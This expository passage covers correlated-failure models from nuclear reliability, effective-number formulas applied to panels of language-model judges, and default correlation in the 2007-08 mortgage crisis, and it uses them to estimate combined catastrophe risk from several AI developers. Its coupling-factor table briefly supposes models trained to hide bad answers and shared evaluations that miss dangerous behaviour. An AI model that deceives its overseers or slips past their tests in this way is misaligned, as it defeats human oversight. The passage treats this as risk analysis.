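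When p is small, β is close to the correlation (ρ) between any two units, but the correlation alone does not determine the cumulative risk. In the earlier example where alignment was either easy or hard, ρ was 0.38 and the cumulative risk over ten attempts was 14.4%. A β of 0.39 gives the same correlation but a cumulative risk of 28%. The cumulative risk is higher because the beta-factor model leaves most of each developer's risk independent, whereas in the easy-or-hard example the shared difficulty of the problem affects almost all of it.

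### When only part of the group fails

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables either every unit in a group or none. Real causes often disable only some of the units, such as two pumps out of three. The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and others developed in 1985, allows for this with a separate parameter for each number of failed units. α₁ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly one unit fails, α₂ is the fraction in which exactly two fail, and so on.

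Suppose engineers have records of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 of the events, two pumps failed in 3, and all three failed in 2, so α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02. If each pump fails once in 1,000 tries, the model gives about a 0.002% chance that all three fail and a 0.0068% chance that at least two do. About two-thirds of that 0.0068% comes from causes that disable exactly two pumps.

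In the same records, a shared cause accounts for 5% of each pump's failures, so β is 0.05. The beta-factor model would therefore put the chance of losing all three pumps at 0.005%, which is two and a half times too high, and the chance of losing at least two at 0.0053%, which is too low. It overstates the risk for a plant that needs one pump out of three and understates it for a plant that needs two.

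Many plant owners use the Multiple Greek Letter model, which expresses the same information through a chain of conditional probabilities. Here β is the chance that a pump's failure has a cause shared with at least one other pump, and γ (gamma) is the chance that a shared cause also affects the third pump. In the example, γ is 0.4.

Shock models describe the process that produces the failures. In the binomial failure rate model, which Vesely adapted in 1977 from work by Marshall and Olkin, shocks hit the whole group at random times. Each shock gives every unit the same chance of failing, independently of the others. If shocks always disable every unit, the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

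If the ten developers face a 10% chance of a shared shock, such as the publication of a flawed safety method that they all adopt, and the shock has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe at any given developer, it adds 2.5% to each developer's risk. A β of 0.5 adds the same amount. Each developer has another 2.5% risk from independent causes.

| | Independent | Beta-factor (β = 0.5) | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|
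| At least one of ten fails | 40.1% | 24.3% | 29.7% |
| At least three fail | 1.2% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| All ten fail | one in ten trillion | 2.5% | one in five million |

Half of the risk is shared in both of the last two columns, yet the chance that all ten developers fail differs between them by a factor of more than 100,000. A shock that usually spares most developers is unlikely to make all ten fail, but it can quite easily make three fail.

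Shock models are harder to fit to data because engineers have to estimate how often shocks occur. Stott and colleagues point out that shocks that cause no failures leave no record.

### Estimates from event databases

US nuclear plants report equipment failures to an industry database. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory read those reports and the plants' reports to the NRC, and pick out the common-cause events. Alpha factors are ratios of event counts, so the analysts can estimate them without knowing how often each pump was called on to start.

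Stott and colleagues warn that engineers who borrow the nuclear figures for spacecraft can go wrong by overlooking how the plants tested their pumps. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α₂ of 1.07% for a pair of motor-driven pumps failing to start. If a plant tests one pump at a time and checks the second only when the first fails, that figure is also β, the chance that a failed pump's partner has failed too. If the plant tests both every time, each double failure counts as two failed pumps, and β is about 2.1% for the same events.

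A β of 1.07% would hardly change the cumulative risk from ten developers who each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, lowering it from 40.1% to 39.8%. For two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 tries, the same β makes a double failure about 12 times as likely as if the pumps failed independently.

The figure also depends on the cause and the type of equipment. Ma and colleagues put α₂ at 1.5% for design failures, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as heat, vibration and debris. Failures from wear or from faults inside the pump are less likely to spread, so they lower the average. Strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, had typical values two to three times higher than the average for all equipment, while pumps and generators had values 40% to 70% lower.

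Analysts counted 164 common-cause events at US plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The whole group failed in 25 of the earlier events and two of the later ones. The decline is good for the plants but makes β harder to estimate. Analysts start with a prior estimate based on a broad set of equipment, then use Bayes's theorem to adjust it to the events for one type. In the 2020 estimates, the prior used events from 1997 to 2015 and the adjustment used events from 2006 to 2020, so events from 2006 to 2015 were counted twice.

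When no common-cause failures have been recorded, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, found only five US reactors of one main type with two or more turbine-driven backup pumps. These pumps had no common-cause failures in 15 years and at most one failure of any other kind, so the published values are close to the prior. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, argue that common-cause failures are too rare for one country to learn enough from its own plants. Several countries began pooling their records in 1994, according to NEA's *ICDE Project Report* (2025).

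Coupling is also weaker between reactors than within one. In an NRC review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, only about 10% involved similar equipment in different reactors at one site. The NRC now tells its analysts to multiply the usual common-cause figures by 0.1 when they apply them between reactors. Protections at different AI developers may likewise be less tightly coupled than protections inside one developer, but this may not hold, since developers hire one another's staff and adopt one another's published methods.

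When a pump fails at a nuclear plant, the owners often test the other pumps, find that they work, and argue that the failure was a one-off. The NRC does not accept this as a reason to lower the common-cause probability, because a bad repair procedure that broke one pump may break another later or in a different way. This rule is worth applying to AI. If one developer's model turned out to be misaligned, clean test results at nine other developers would not show that the cause was confined to the first.

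### Coupling factors for AI

Engineers' lists for pumps carry over to AI fairly directly. The table below is an analogy, and nobody has estimated β for any row.

| Coupling factor | Counterpart in a power plant | How one cause could reach several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design | Most leading language models are transformers, so a weakness in that design could appear in all of them. |
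| Training data | Cooling water, which can carry debris into every pump | Developers collect much of the same text from the internet, including any text that teaches a model to deceive. |
| Post-training method | Manufacture and installation | If a common way of rewarding good answers also rewards hiding bad ones, every developer that uses it may get models that hide things. |
| Evaluation suites | Test and calibration procedures | A dangerous behaviour that a shared set of tests misses would pass at every developer that relies on those tests. |
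| Hardware and software | Parts from one supplier | Attackers could use one flaw in a chip or a widely used program to steal or alter several developers' models. |
| Staff and norms | Maintenance crews and management | People who trained together or move between companies may overlook the same dangers. |

A shared architecture, data source or training method affects whether the models turn out misaligned. Shared tests affect whether anyone notices the misalignment, so they make the protections more likely to fail together. When one developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe, these two kinds of dependence push the total risk in opposite directions, so an analyst should not combine all six rows into one β.

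Developers can also belong to several groups at once. Kančev and Čepin proposed a version of the beta-factor model in 2012 that gives each group its own β, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applied it to software. Suppose all ten developers share an architecture that accounts for 10% of each one's risk, and four of them also share a post-training method that accounts for another 20% of theirs. The cumulative risk is then 35.2%, compared with 37.2% if they share only the architecture, and the chance that those four fail together is about 1.5%.

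The Sequoyah pumps are a reason to be cautious about treating visible differences as evidence of independence. Two developers with different architectures might still use the same post-training method, just as the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both relied on packing. Research on how often different AI models make the same errors gives some evidence of coupling, but it does not provide an estimate of β for catastrophes.

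### Whether a guessed β is worth having

Nuclear engineers can estimate β from hundreds of common-cause events. AI has had no catastrophes, so any β for it would be a guess, and putting a guess into a formula can make it look better founded than it is. The guess would also mislead if people repeated it without saying where it came from, as happens with p(doom).

Leaving β out is also a guess, because multiplying ten probabilities of 95% sets β to zero, a value that the history of nuclear plants gives good reason to reject. Engineers were in a similar position in 1975. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of WASH-1400's procedure for common mode failures "extremely weak," and the field responded by improving the estimates rather than going back to multiplying as if failures were independent.

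The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, lists common-cause failures among the new problems that digital controls bring to nuclear plants. Shorthill and colleagues had too few records of software failures to estimate β, so they adapted a method that scores a system's defences. For hardware, an analyst grades eight features, including redundancy, separation, testing and safety culture, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade carries points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. All As give a β of 0.3, all Cs about 0.017 and all Es 0.001.

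The software version gave more weight to diversity and human involvement, and raised the upper limit from 0.3 to 0.999, because copies of one program contain the same faults. Many copies of one AI model would score near that limit for any flaw in the weights. An analyst could grade AI developers similarly, but the hardware limits of 0.001 and 0.3 came from observed failures, and no comparable data exist for AI. Grading would mostly be a way to make people state which coupling factors they think matter.

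Smaller incidents might eventually supply some data for estimating alpha factors, which require only counts of events. Researchers could record how often a safety flaw at one developer also turns up at others. However, the NRC has found that past event counts will understate the coupling of design faults that would spread widely but have rarely occurred. The flaw that would cause a catastrophe may well be of that kind.

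How much an error in β matters depends on the question. For ten developers at 5% each, uncertainty about p matters more. Any β between 0 and 0.5 gives a cumulative risk between 24.3% and 40.1%, while lowering p to 1% with β at zero gives 9.6%. For protections inside one developer, β can matter more. In the earlier example of three protections that each fail 40% of the time, the chance that all three fail rises from 6.4% to 8.5% if β is 0.1 and to 20.6% if it is 0.5. If each fails only 1% of the time, a β of 0.1 raises the chance that all three fail from one in a million to one in a thousand. The better the individual protections are, the more the result depends on β, so a developer that claims to have three very good and independent safeguards is relying mostly on a value of β that it has not measured.

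## The effective number of independent attempts

The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would give the same result as n correlated ones with the same per-attempt risk. If ten developers each have a 5% risk but share so many causes of failure that their cumulative risk is only 14.3%, their ten attempts are equivalent to three independent ones, because 1 − 0.95³ is 14.3%. This number is easier to picture than a β or a correlation, but it depends on which result we match.

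### Kish's formula

The best-known version comes from survey research. The statistician Leslie Kish published it in 1965 for surveys that question people in groups, such as households, whose members tend to answer alike. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a study of patients grouped by medical practice, describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a practice are identical and measuring more than one of them adds no information.

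Kish's formula gives the number of independent attempts whose average score would have the same variance as the average score of the actual attempts. Each attempt scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it goes well, so the average score is the share of attempts that fail. Every attempt has the same risk p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ.

- One score has a variance of p(1 − p), written σ².
- The variance of the sum of n scores is the n separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which makes σ²[n + n(n − 1)ρ].
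- Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.
- The average of m independent scores has a variance of σ²/m.

The last two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent attempts, m, equals the actual number, n, when the correlation ρ is 0, and equals 1 when ρ is 1. For any ρ in between, m stays below 1/ρ however many attempts there are. This is because mρ = nρ / (nρ + 1 − ρ), which is less than 1 since the denominator is larger than the numerator.

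| Correlation (ρ) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rating agency Moody's used a related figure, its diversity score, for pools of debt.

### Nine models worth about two

Companies and researchers often use panels of language models as judges, for tasks such as grading another model's answers, and hope that the judges will correct one another's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement one such panel contained. Its nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's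 answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

The models were wrong 32.5% of the time on average. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, so by Kish's formula the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The ceiling is 1/0.391, about 2.6, so adding any number of models with equally correlated errors would add less than half a vote. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average.

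Errors were only slightly less correlated between model families (0.389 on average) than within them (about 0.436). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, because it made their errors more alike.

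If the nine models' errors were independent and every question were equally difficult, all nine would be right on 0.675^9, or about 3%, of the questions and all wrong on 0.325^9, or about 0.004%. In fact they were all right on 29% and all wrong on 5.1%. The paper says that independence predicts fewer than one question in each of these groups. That is true of the all-wrong group, but all nine should have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 questions.

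A hard question can make every model fail, much as a hard alignment problem could make every developer fail. Kohli tested how much of the correlation this explains by shuffling each model's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so the kind of difficulty that divides people explains little of the 0.391. Some questions may still be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement does not reveal. The reason errors coincide doesn't affect the effective number, which only describes how often they do.

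### A different number for each question

The same nine models have different effective numbers when m, the effective number, is chosen to match a failure rate. At least one model was wrong on 71% of the questions, and solving 1 − (1 − p)^m = 0.71 with an error rate p of 32.5% gives an m of about 3.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1%, and solving p^m = 0.051 gives about 2.6.

| Result to be matched | Nine models | Nine independent models | Effective number |
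|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 71% | 97% | 3.2 |
| Chance that all are wrong | 5.1% | 0.004% | 2.6 |
| Variance of the share that are wrong (Kish) | | | 2.2 |

The three figures are fairly close here, but using one in place of another still gives wrong answers. With Kish's 2.18, the cumulative formula predicts that at least one model errs on 58% of the questions, compared with the actual 71%, and that all nine err on 8.6%, compared with the actual 5.1%.

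Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found larger differences. They gave the same kind of sentence task, and two similar ones, to 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and analyzed the same votes in three ways. Kish's formula again gave about two, between 1.97 and 2.23 depending on the task. Calculating how many randomly chosen people would come as close as the panel to the full spread of human answers gave between 2.3 and 3.75. Matching the variety of the errors instead gave between 4.2 and 6.5.

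All 32 models were wrong on 38 of the 1,000 questions in the sentence task. Their average error rate was 34%, so the effective number of independent models, based on the chance that all are wrong, is about 3.0, compared with 2.6 for Kohli's nine. More than tripling the number of judges made a unanimous error only slightly less common.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, applied Kish's formula to a panel at Amazon that checked whether product descriptions supported a stated feature, such as a colour. The panel had 21 judges, made by giving each of seven model families three differently worded prompts. The correlation between the judges' errors averaged 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.34, seven judges from seven families would give 2.3 effective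 votes, so the other 14 judges added about 0.3 of a vote.

An effective number of two or three does not show whether a panel is useful. The Amazon panel was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for its best single judge, whereas a majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best model. But the Amazon figures may overstate the panel's accuracy. When most judges agreed with the dataset's original label, Scarinci and colleagues usually accepted that label without a human check, so if the label was wrong, the panel's answer would still be counted as correct. An expert reviewed 400 such cases and overturned 12.

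### Why Kish's figure does not give the cumulative risk

Li and colleagues note that Kish's effective number applies to averaging the errors, which is appropriate for a survey. But when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk depends on the probability that no attempt fails, and the variance of the share of failed attempts does not determine that probability.

Two earlier examples, each with ten developers at 5% risk, show how far apart the answers can be. In one, alignment was either easy or hard for everybody. In the other, a shared cause that affected all developers at once accounted for 39% of each developer's risk. The correlation between developers is about 0.38 in both examples, so Kish's effective number is about 2.3.

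| | Easy or hard alignment | Shared cause (β = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Kish's effective number for ten attempts | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Chance that at least one of ten fails | 14.4% | 28.1% |
| Effective number for that chance | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.004% | 2.0% |
| Effective number for that chance | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Putting 2.3 into the cumulative formula gives a risk of about 11%, which is too low in both cases. This happens because, when p is small, Kish's figure gives nearly the lowest cumulative risk possible for that p and ρ. In this example the risk must be at least about 10.6%, but many patterns of dependence could make it much higher. Using Kish's formula to correct the 40.1% for independent attempts would therefore probably lower it too much.

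The 1/ρ ceiling on Kish's number does not carry over either. With 100 developers, Kish's number rises only to 2.6, but the effective number for the chance of at least one failure rises to about 12 in the easy-or-hard example and 61 in the shared-cause example. In both examples each developer adds some risk of its own, so the cumulative risk can keep growing even when the correlation is high.

### Equal correlations with different chances of total failure

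The effective number for total failure can also differ between groups with the same p, ρ and n. Suppose three developers each have a 10% risk, and there are 100 series of three attempts under two models.

| Result of a series | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 76 | 79 |
| Exactly one failure | 21 | 12 |
| Exactly two failures | 0 | 9 |
| All three fail | 3 | 0 |

In both models, each developer fails in ten of the 100 series, and any two developers fail together in three. The correlation for every pair is (0.03 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.22, which makes Kish's effective number 2.1. But all three developers fail together in three of the 100 series in model A and in none in model B.

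Model A could describe three developers who all use the same safety method. Model B could describe three developers where each pair shares a method that the third does not use, and no two of these methods ever fail at once. Comparing the developers two at a time could not distinguish the models, however much data were available. If a catastrophe required all three developers to fail, the risk would be 3% in model A and zero in model B. If two failures were enough, the risk would be 3% in model A and 9% in model B.

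The range is wider in larger groups. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) considers 100 borrowers who each have a 1.7% chance of defaulting, with a correlation of one-sixth between any two. Depending on the pattern of dependence, the number of defaults that a lender can be 99% sure will not be exceeded is anywhere from 2 to 55. A standard credit-industry model gives 29. Kish's effective number is 5.7 for all of these patterns. Raising the correlation to one-half widens the range to between 1 and 93.

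Fontana and colleagues also proved that, if the borrowers are interchangeable, every pattern with a given p and ρ is a mixture of simple patterns in which the number of defaults can take at most three values. Models A and B are two of these simple patterns.

*Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) studies the narrower family of models in which one unknown shared factor sets every borrower's risk. In these models, p and ρ matter most for the number of defaults, except at the extreme percentiles. Those percentiles, which usually include total failure, depend on how likely the shared factor is to take its worst values.

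The missing information is how larger groups of attempts are correlated. *More, better or different?* (2024), which is about the accuracy of juries, points out that reconstructing a correlated distribution takes the correlations among every group of jurors, and that pairs alone give only a bound on the chance of a correct verdict. Fully describing even ten interchangeable attempts takes ten numbers, and p and ρ are only two of them.

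### What a number for AI attempts would take

Li and Hai (2026) made a measurement of this kind with plentiful data in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. A committee accepted an item if at least k of its n members approved it, which is the threshold condition with approvals in place of failures.

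Using half of the items, they estimated how often each model approved good and bad items, and how strongly each pair of models' approvals were correlated on each kind. They then predicted the losses from mistaken decisions on the other half for every value of k. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, predictions using the full set of correlations scored 0.967, those using a simplified version with one shared factor scored 0.906, and those assuming independence scored 0.840. To extend the pairwise correlations to whole committees, they had to assume a particular mathematical form for the dependence, which they could check only because they had held back half of the items.

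The correlation could not be estimated for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because a model that almost always gives the same answer provides almost no information about when it gives the other one. This problem is most severe for AI catastrophes, since no attempt so far has caused one.

Another obstacle is that estimating the effective number takes many series of attempts. Kohli's 1,000 questions each gave a series of nine attempts, and the estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 series. The world will have only one series of attempts to build very capable AI. Even if it could be repeated, rare outcomes would take far more series to measure than errors that occur a third of the time. In the easy-or-hard example, all ten developers fail in about one series in 26,000, so by the rule of three researchers would need roughly 79,000 series for a 95% chance of seeing this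 at least once.

Smaller incidents could supply some data, as they could for alpha factors, but researchers would have to record which models failed together each time, because an average correlation would not distinguish model A from model B. An effective number of two for sentence comparisons is not evidence that ten AI developers are equivalent to two independent ones.

Without such data, an analyst has to estimate how likely each shared cause is and how many developers it would affect. Those estimates are enough to calculate the chance of one failure, of k failures or of total failure directly, as with the easy and hard worlds. The effective number of 3.0 in that example was calculated from the cumulative risk of 14.4%, so it describes that risk and could not have been used to find it.

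## Default correlation in the mortgage securities collapse of 2007 and 2008

Between 2004 and 2007, banks turned risky home loans into securities that rating agencies classed as almost riskless. The securities could be that safe only if the loans didn't default together. Lenders, unlike AI developers, had records of many past defaults, but the agencies had little data on how often mortgage securities failed together.

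### Pools and tranches

Suppose a bank buys two loans. Each repays $1 or, with a 10% chance, defaults and repays nothing. The bank then sells two claims on the repayments, each promising $1. The first dollar repaid goes to the senior claim and the second goes to the junior claim. The junior claim fails if either loan defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do.

If the loans default independently, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim 1% of the time, so the senior claim is much safer than either loan. If the loans always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time, and the senior claim is no safer than either loan.

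Bankers call the first step pooling and the ranked claims tranches. The example comes from *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), which then adds a third loan and a third claim. If the loans are independent, the three claims fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, so two of the three are now safer than the loans behind them. The most junior claim is an any-failure case, the middle one has a threshold of two, and the most senior is an all-failure case.

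Suppose the pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default. A claim that fails when ten or more of them default fails 2.8% of the time if the loans are independent and 5% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. A claim that fails when 20 or more default fails about one time in ten million if the loans are independent, but still 5% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Assuming independence makes the most senior claims look almost perfectly safe, and a mistake about correlation matters most for those claims.

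### Moody's diversity score

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely they are to default or how much investors can expect to lose. Coval and colleagues reproduce figures from the agency Fitch in which about 0.2% of company bonds with the top grade, AAA, defaulted within ten years, compared with 3.7% for BBB, a grade near the bottom of what investors regard as safe. The agencies had long graded each company's bonds separately, without estimating how defaults were correlated, but they needed that estimate to grade tranches.

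In *Statement of Gary Witt*, Witt (2010) described one way to account for correlated defaults to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government. He had been a managing director in the Moody's group that rated these securities. Moody's replaced the real pool with a smaller number of independent bonds, called that number the diversity score, and did its calculations on those bonds.

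In Witt's example, the grade of a senior claim depends heavily on the pool's diversity score. The pool holds 100 bonds of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of default, and a senior claim of $70 million fails if losses exceed $30 million. With a diversity score of 10, the pool is treated as ten independent bonds of $10 million. The senior claim then fails if four or more of them default, which has a chance of about one in 1,000 and would earn the third-highest grade. With a score of 20, the claim fails if seven or more of 20 bonds default, which has a chance of about one in 30,000 and clearly earns the highest grade.

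At first Moody's calculated the diversity score by sorting company bonds into industries and letting each industry add no more than five. For pools of other securities, it used the number of independent bonds whose defaults would have the same mean and standard deviation as those in the real pool. Kish's effective number is based on the same idea, and Witt gives the same ceiling for the score, 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two securities in the pool. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14% between two mortgage securities of the same type, so a pool made up only of these could never score much above seven.

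Witt understood the correlations to be analysts' educated guesses, because hardly any such securities had defaulted. The correlations were 3% between some types of home-loan securities and zero between home loans and commercial mortgages.

About a third of a typical early pool was home-mortgage securities and a quarter was commercial-mortgage securities, with the rest spread over credit cards, aircraft leases, manufactured housing and other assets. After heavy losses on several of these other assets, buyers turned to mortgages. The average score for the riskier kind of pool, made mainly of BBB securities, fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

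Witt told the commission that the method later became unsuitable for the pools. It had to represent more than a hundred bonds with fewer and fewer imaginary ones, until the imaginary pool no longer resembled the real one. In August 2004 he published a replacement that kept the diversity score but built correlation into the model. Moody's chose a different model for mortgage pools in June 2005.

### The Gaussian copula

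The model that Moody's chose was the Gaussian copula, which the other agencies and the investment banks were already adopting. In its simplest form, it gives each loan a score:

score = w × M + √(1 − w²) × Z.

Each loan's score combines M, a number that all the loans share, such as the state of the economy, and Z, a number that belongs to that loan alone. Both come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loan with a 5% default risk defaults if its score falls in the lowest 5%. The weight w sets how much M counts toward the score, and the correlation between any two scores is w².

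Suppose w² is 0.2. Each loan then has a 3.3% chance of default in an average economy (M = 0), a 20% chance in a severe slump (M = −2), and about a 1% chance when M is 1. Once M is fixed, the loans default independently, so the copula is a version of the earlier formula for an unknown risk that all attempts share.

The table shows what this does to claims on 100 loans that each default with probability 5%.

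| The claim fails if at least | Independent | Copula, score correlation 0.2 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loan defaults | 99.4% | 84.7% | 5% |
| 10 loans default | 2.8% | 15.7% | 5% |
| 20 loans default | one in ten million | 3.0% | 5% |
| 40 loans default | practically zero | 0.11% | 5% |

The claim that fails at ten defaults is riskier under partial correlation than under either extreme. An analyst who checked only the two outer columns would put its risk between 2.8% and 5% and be wrong by a factor of three.

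A correlation of 0.2 between scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between defaults. By Kish's formula, 100 loans with that default correlation are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. Fifteen independent loans have a 3.6% chance of losing at least a fifth of the pool, close to the copula's 3.0%. But their chance of losing at least two-fifths is about one in 19,000, compared with one in 870 under the copula. The diversity score had the same weakness. In a 2004 paper, Witt found that it produced much lower expected losses for the top grade than either his own model or the copula.

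Witt had doubts about the copula too. Statisticians know the distribution behind it for its thin tails, so it gives extreme outcomes very low probabilities. He also thought errors in simulations were hard to catch. Broer wrote in *Securitisation Bubbles* that the results depended heavily on a single correlation that often required subjective judgement.

Moody's set the correlation between scores at 27% for two subprime securities (ones backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit) issued a year apart. At a 5% default risk, this gives a default correlation of about 8.5%. Moody's had previously used 14%, regardless of the years of issue. Witt says that in hindsight both sets of correlations should have been higher, but that the data available in 2005 would not have justified much higher ones.

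### Pooling the tranches again

The middle tranches of mortgage securities were hard to sell, so bankers pooled tranches from many securities, cut the pool into new tranches, and sold these as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the commission's final report, the rating agencies gave most of the new tranches AAA ratings because they believed that if one BBB security went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

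In the example with two loans, the junior claim fails 19% of the time. If a bank pools two such claims from separate pairs of loans and splits the pool into a new senior and a new junior claim, the new senior claim fails only when both of the original junior claims fail. If the loans are independent, this happens 3.6% of the time, so the bank has made a claim safer than the loans by pooling claims that were riskier than them.

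Coval and colleagues tested how much small errors affect this second step. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years and each repaying half its value if it defaulted. The middle tranche of each pool lost money once losses passed 6% of the pool, which takes 13 defaults. The senior tranche lost money once losses passed 12%. The middle tranche lost money about 2% of the time, which was rare enough for the lowest BBB grade, and the senior tranche got AAA.

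They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and cut the new pool at the same two points. Everything above the bottom 6% received a AAA rating. The ratings changed as follows when they altered one assumption at a time (pluses and minuses are omitted).

| Assumption about the bonds | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values (5% default risk, correlation 20%) | AAA | AAA |
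| Default risk 7.5% | AAA | BBB |
| Default risk 10% | A | below the scale |
| Correlation 40% | A | B |
| Correlation 60% | BBB | C |

When default risk doubled to 10%, the senior tranche of an original pool lost 0.01% of its expected payout, the middle tranche lost 8%, and the middle tranche of the second pool lost half. Pooling 40 middle tranches averages out bad luck in any one of them, but not an error that applies to all 40. Higher default risk makes each of them somewhat more likely to fail, so the share of the second pool that fails rises past the 6% cushion.

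The correlations in the simulation are also smaller than their labels. The published failure rates match a copula in which the 20% label is the weight w, so the correlation between scores is 0.04 and the correlation between defaults only about 0.01. Read the same way, the 40% and 60% labels correspond to default correlations of about 0.04 and 0.13. An error of about three percentage points in the default correlation was enough to turn an AAA tranche into one graded B, well below the level investors regard as safe.

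### The downgrades

By 2006 a typical CDO of this kind held little besides securities tied to housing. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that in 534 of them issued between 2005 and 2007, on average 70% of the assets were securities backed by home loans and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the collateral dated from 2005 and 2006, and a fall in house prices would affect almost all of it at once.

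House prices fell, and many subprime borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. The losses and downgrades that followed were far larger than the ratings had implied.

- Moody's downgraded 31% of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs of this kind in 2007, including 14% of those that had started at AAA, according to figures that Coval and colleagues cite.
- Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs in 2007. The agencies later cut 27 of them to "junk", the grades for speculative bonds.
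- Across all kinds of pooled securities, Moody's downgraded more than 36,000 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third had been AAA. The average cut in 2008 was 5.6 steps on the rating scale. During the 2001–2002 recession, the average cut for company bonds was 1.8 steps.
- By February 2009, financial institutions had written down the value of their assets by $520 billion because of the crisis, and 42% of that came from these CDOs.

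A downgrade is a change in a rating agency's opinion, and a write-down is an estimate of lost value, often based on market prices in a panic. Neither is a missed payment, and the distinction turned out to matter for judging how wrong the ratings had been.

### Wrong models or bad incentives

Angelides (2010), who chaired the commission, asked Moody's whether the models were flawed, or whether the ratings were skewed because bankers paid for them or because the company was chasing profits and market share.

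There is strong evidence that the models were wrong, but the error could have been in the default probabilities, the correlations, or both. Witt thinks the central mistake was about house prices. Moody's based its models on fairly recent data, and prices had not fallen nationwide since the Great Depression. Fitch had the same problem. On a call in March 2007, its staff told an investment firm that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few percent a year, and that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period.

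Leaving out the possibility that house prices fall can make an analyst underestimate both the default rate and the correlation between defaults. Suppose there is a 90% chance that prices hold up and each of 100 loans has a 3.3% chance of default, and a 10% chance that prices fall and each loan has a 20% chance. The average default rate is 5%. An analyst whose records cover only good years would find a default rate of 3.3% and no correlation, because defaults are independent in those years. The analyst would estimate the chance of 20 or more defaults at below one in a billion, when the true chance is 5.4%. Raising the default rate to 5% while still assuming independence would increase the estimate only to one in ten million, so most of the error comes from leaving out the shared cause.

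There is also evidence for the bad-incentives explanation. Issuers could drop an agency whose ratings they disliked, which is known as rating shopping. Witt recalled that when Moody's tightened its standards for commercial-mortgage securities at the start of the crisis, its share of that market fell from about 75% to 25%. US regulators published an internal message from another episode. In it, an analyst said of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

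Benmelech and Dlugosz examined whether rating shopping contributed to the downgrades. After controlling for a security's type and year, they found that a tranche with one rating was 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than one with three. Among AAA tranches, those with one rating were 13.8 points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. But more than 80% of all tranches had two or three ratings, and the agencies usually agreed, so shopping for one lenient agency can't account for most of the collapse. Agencies competing for the same business might all have become lenient, however.

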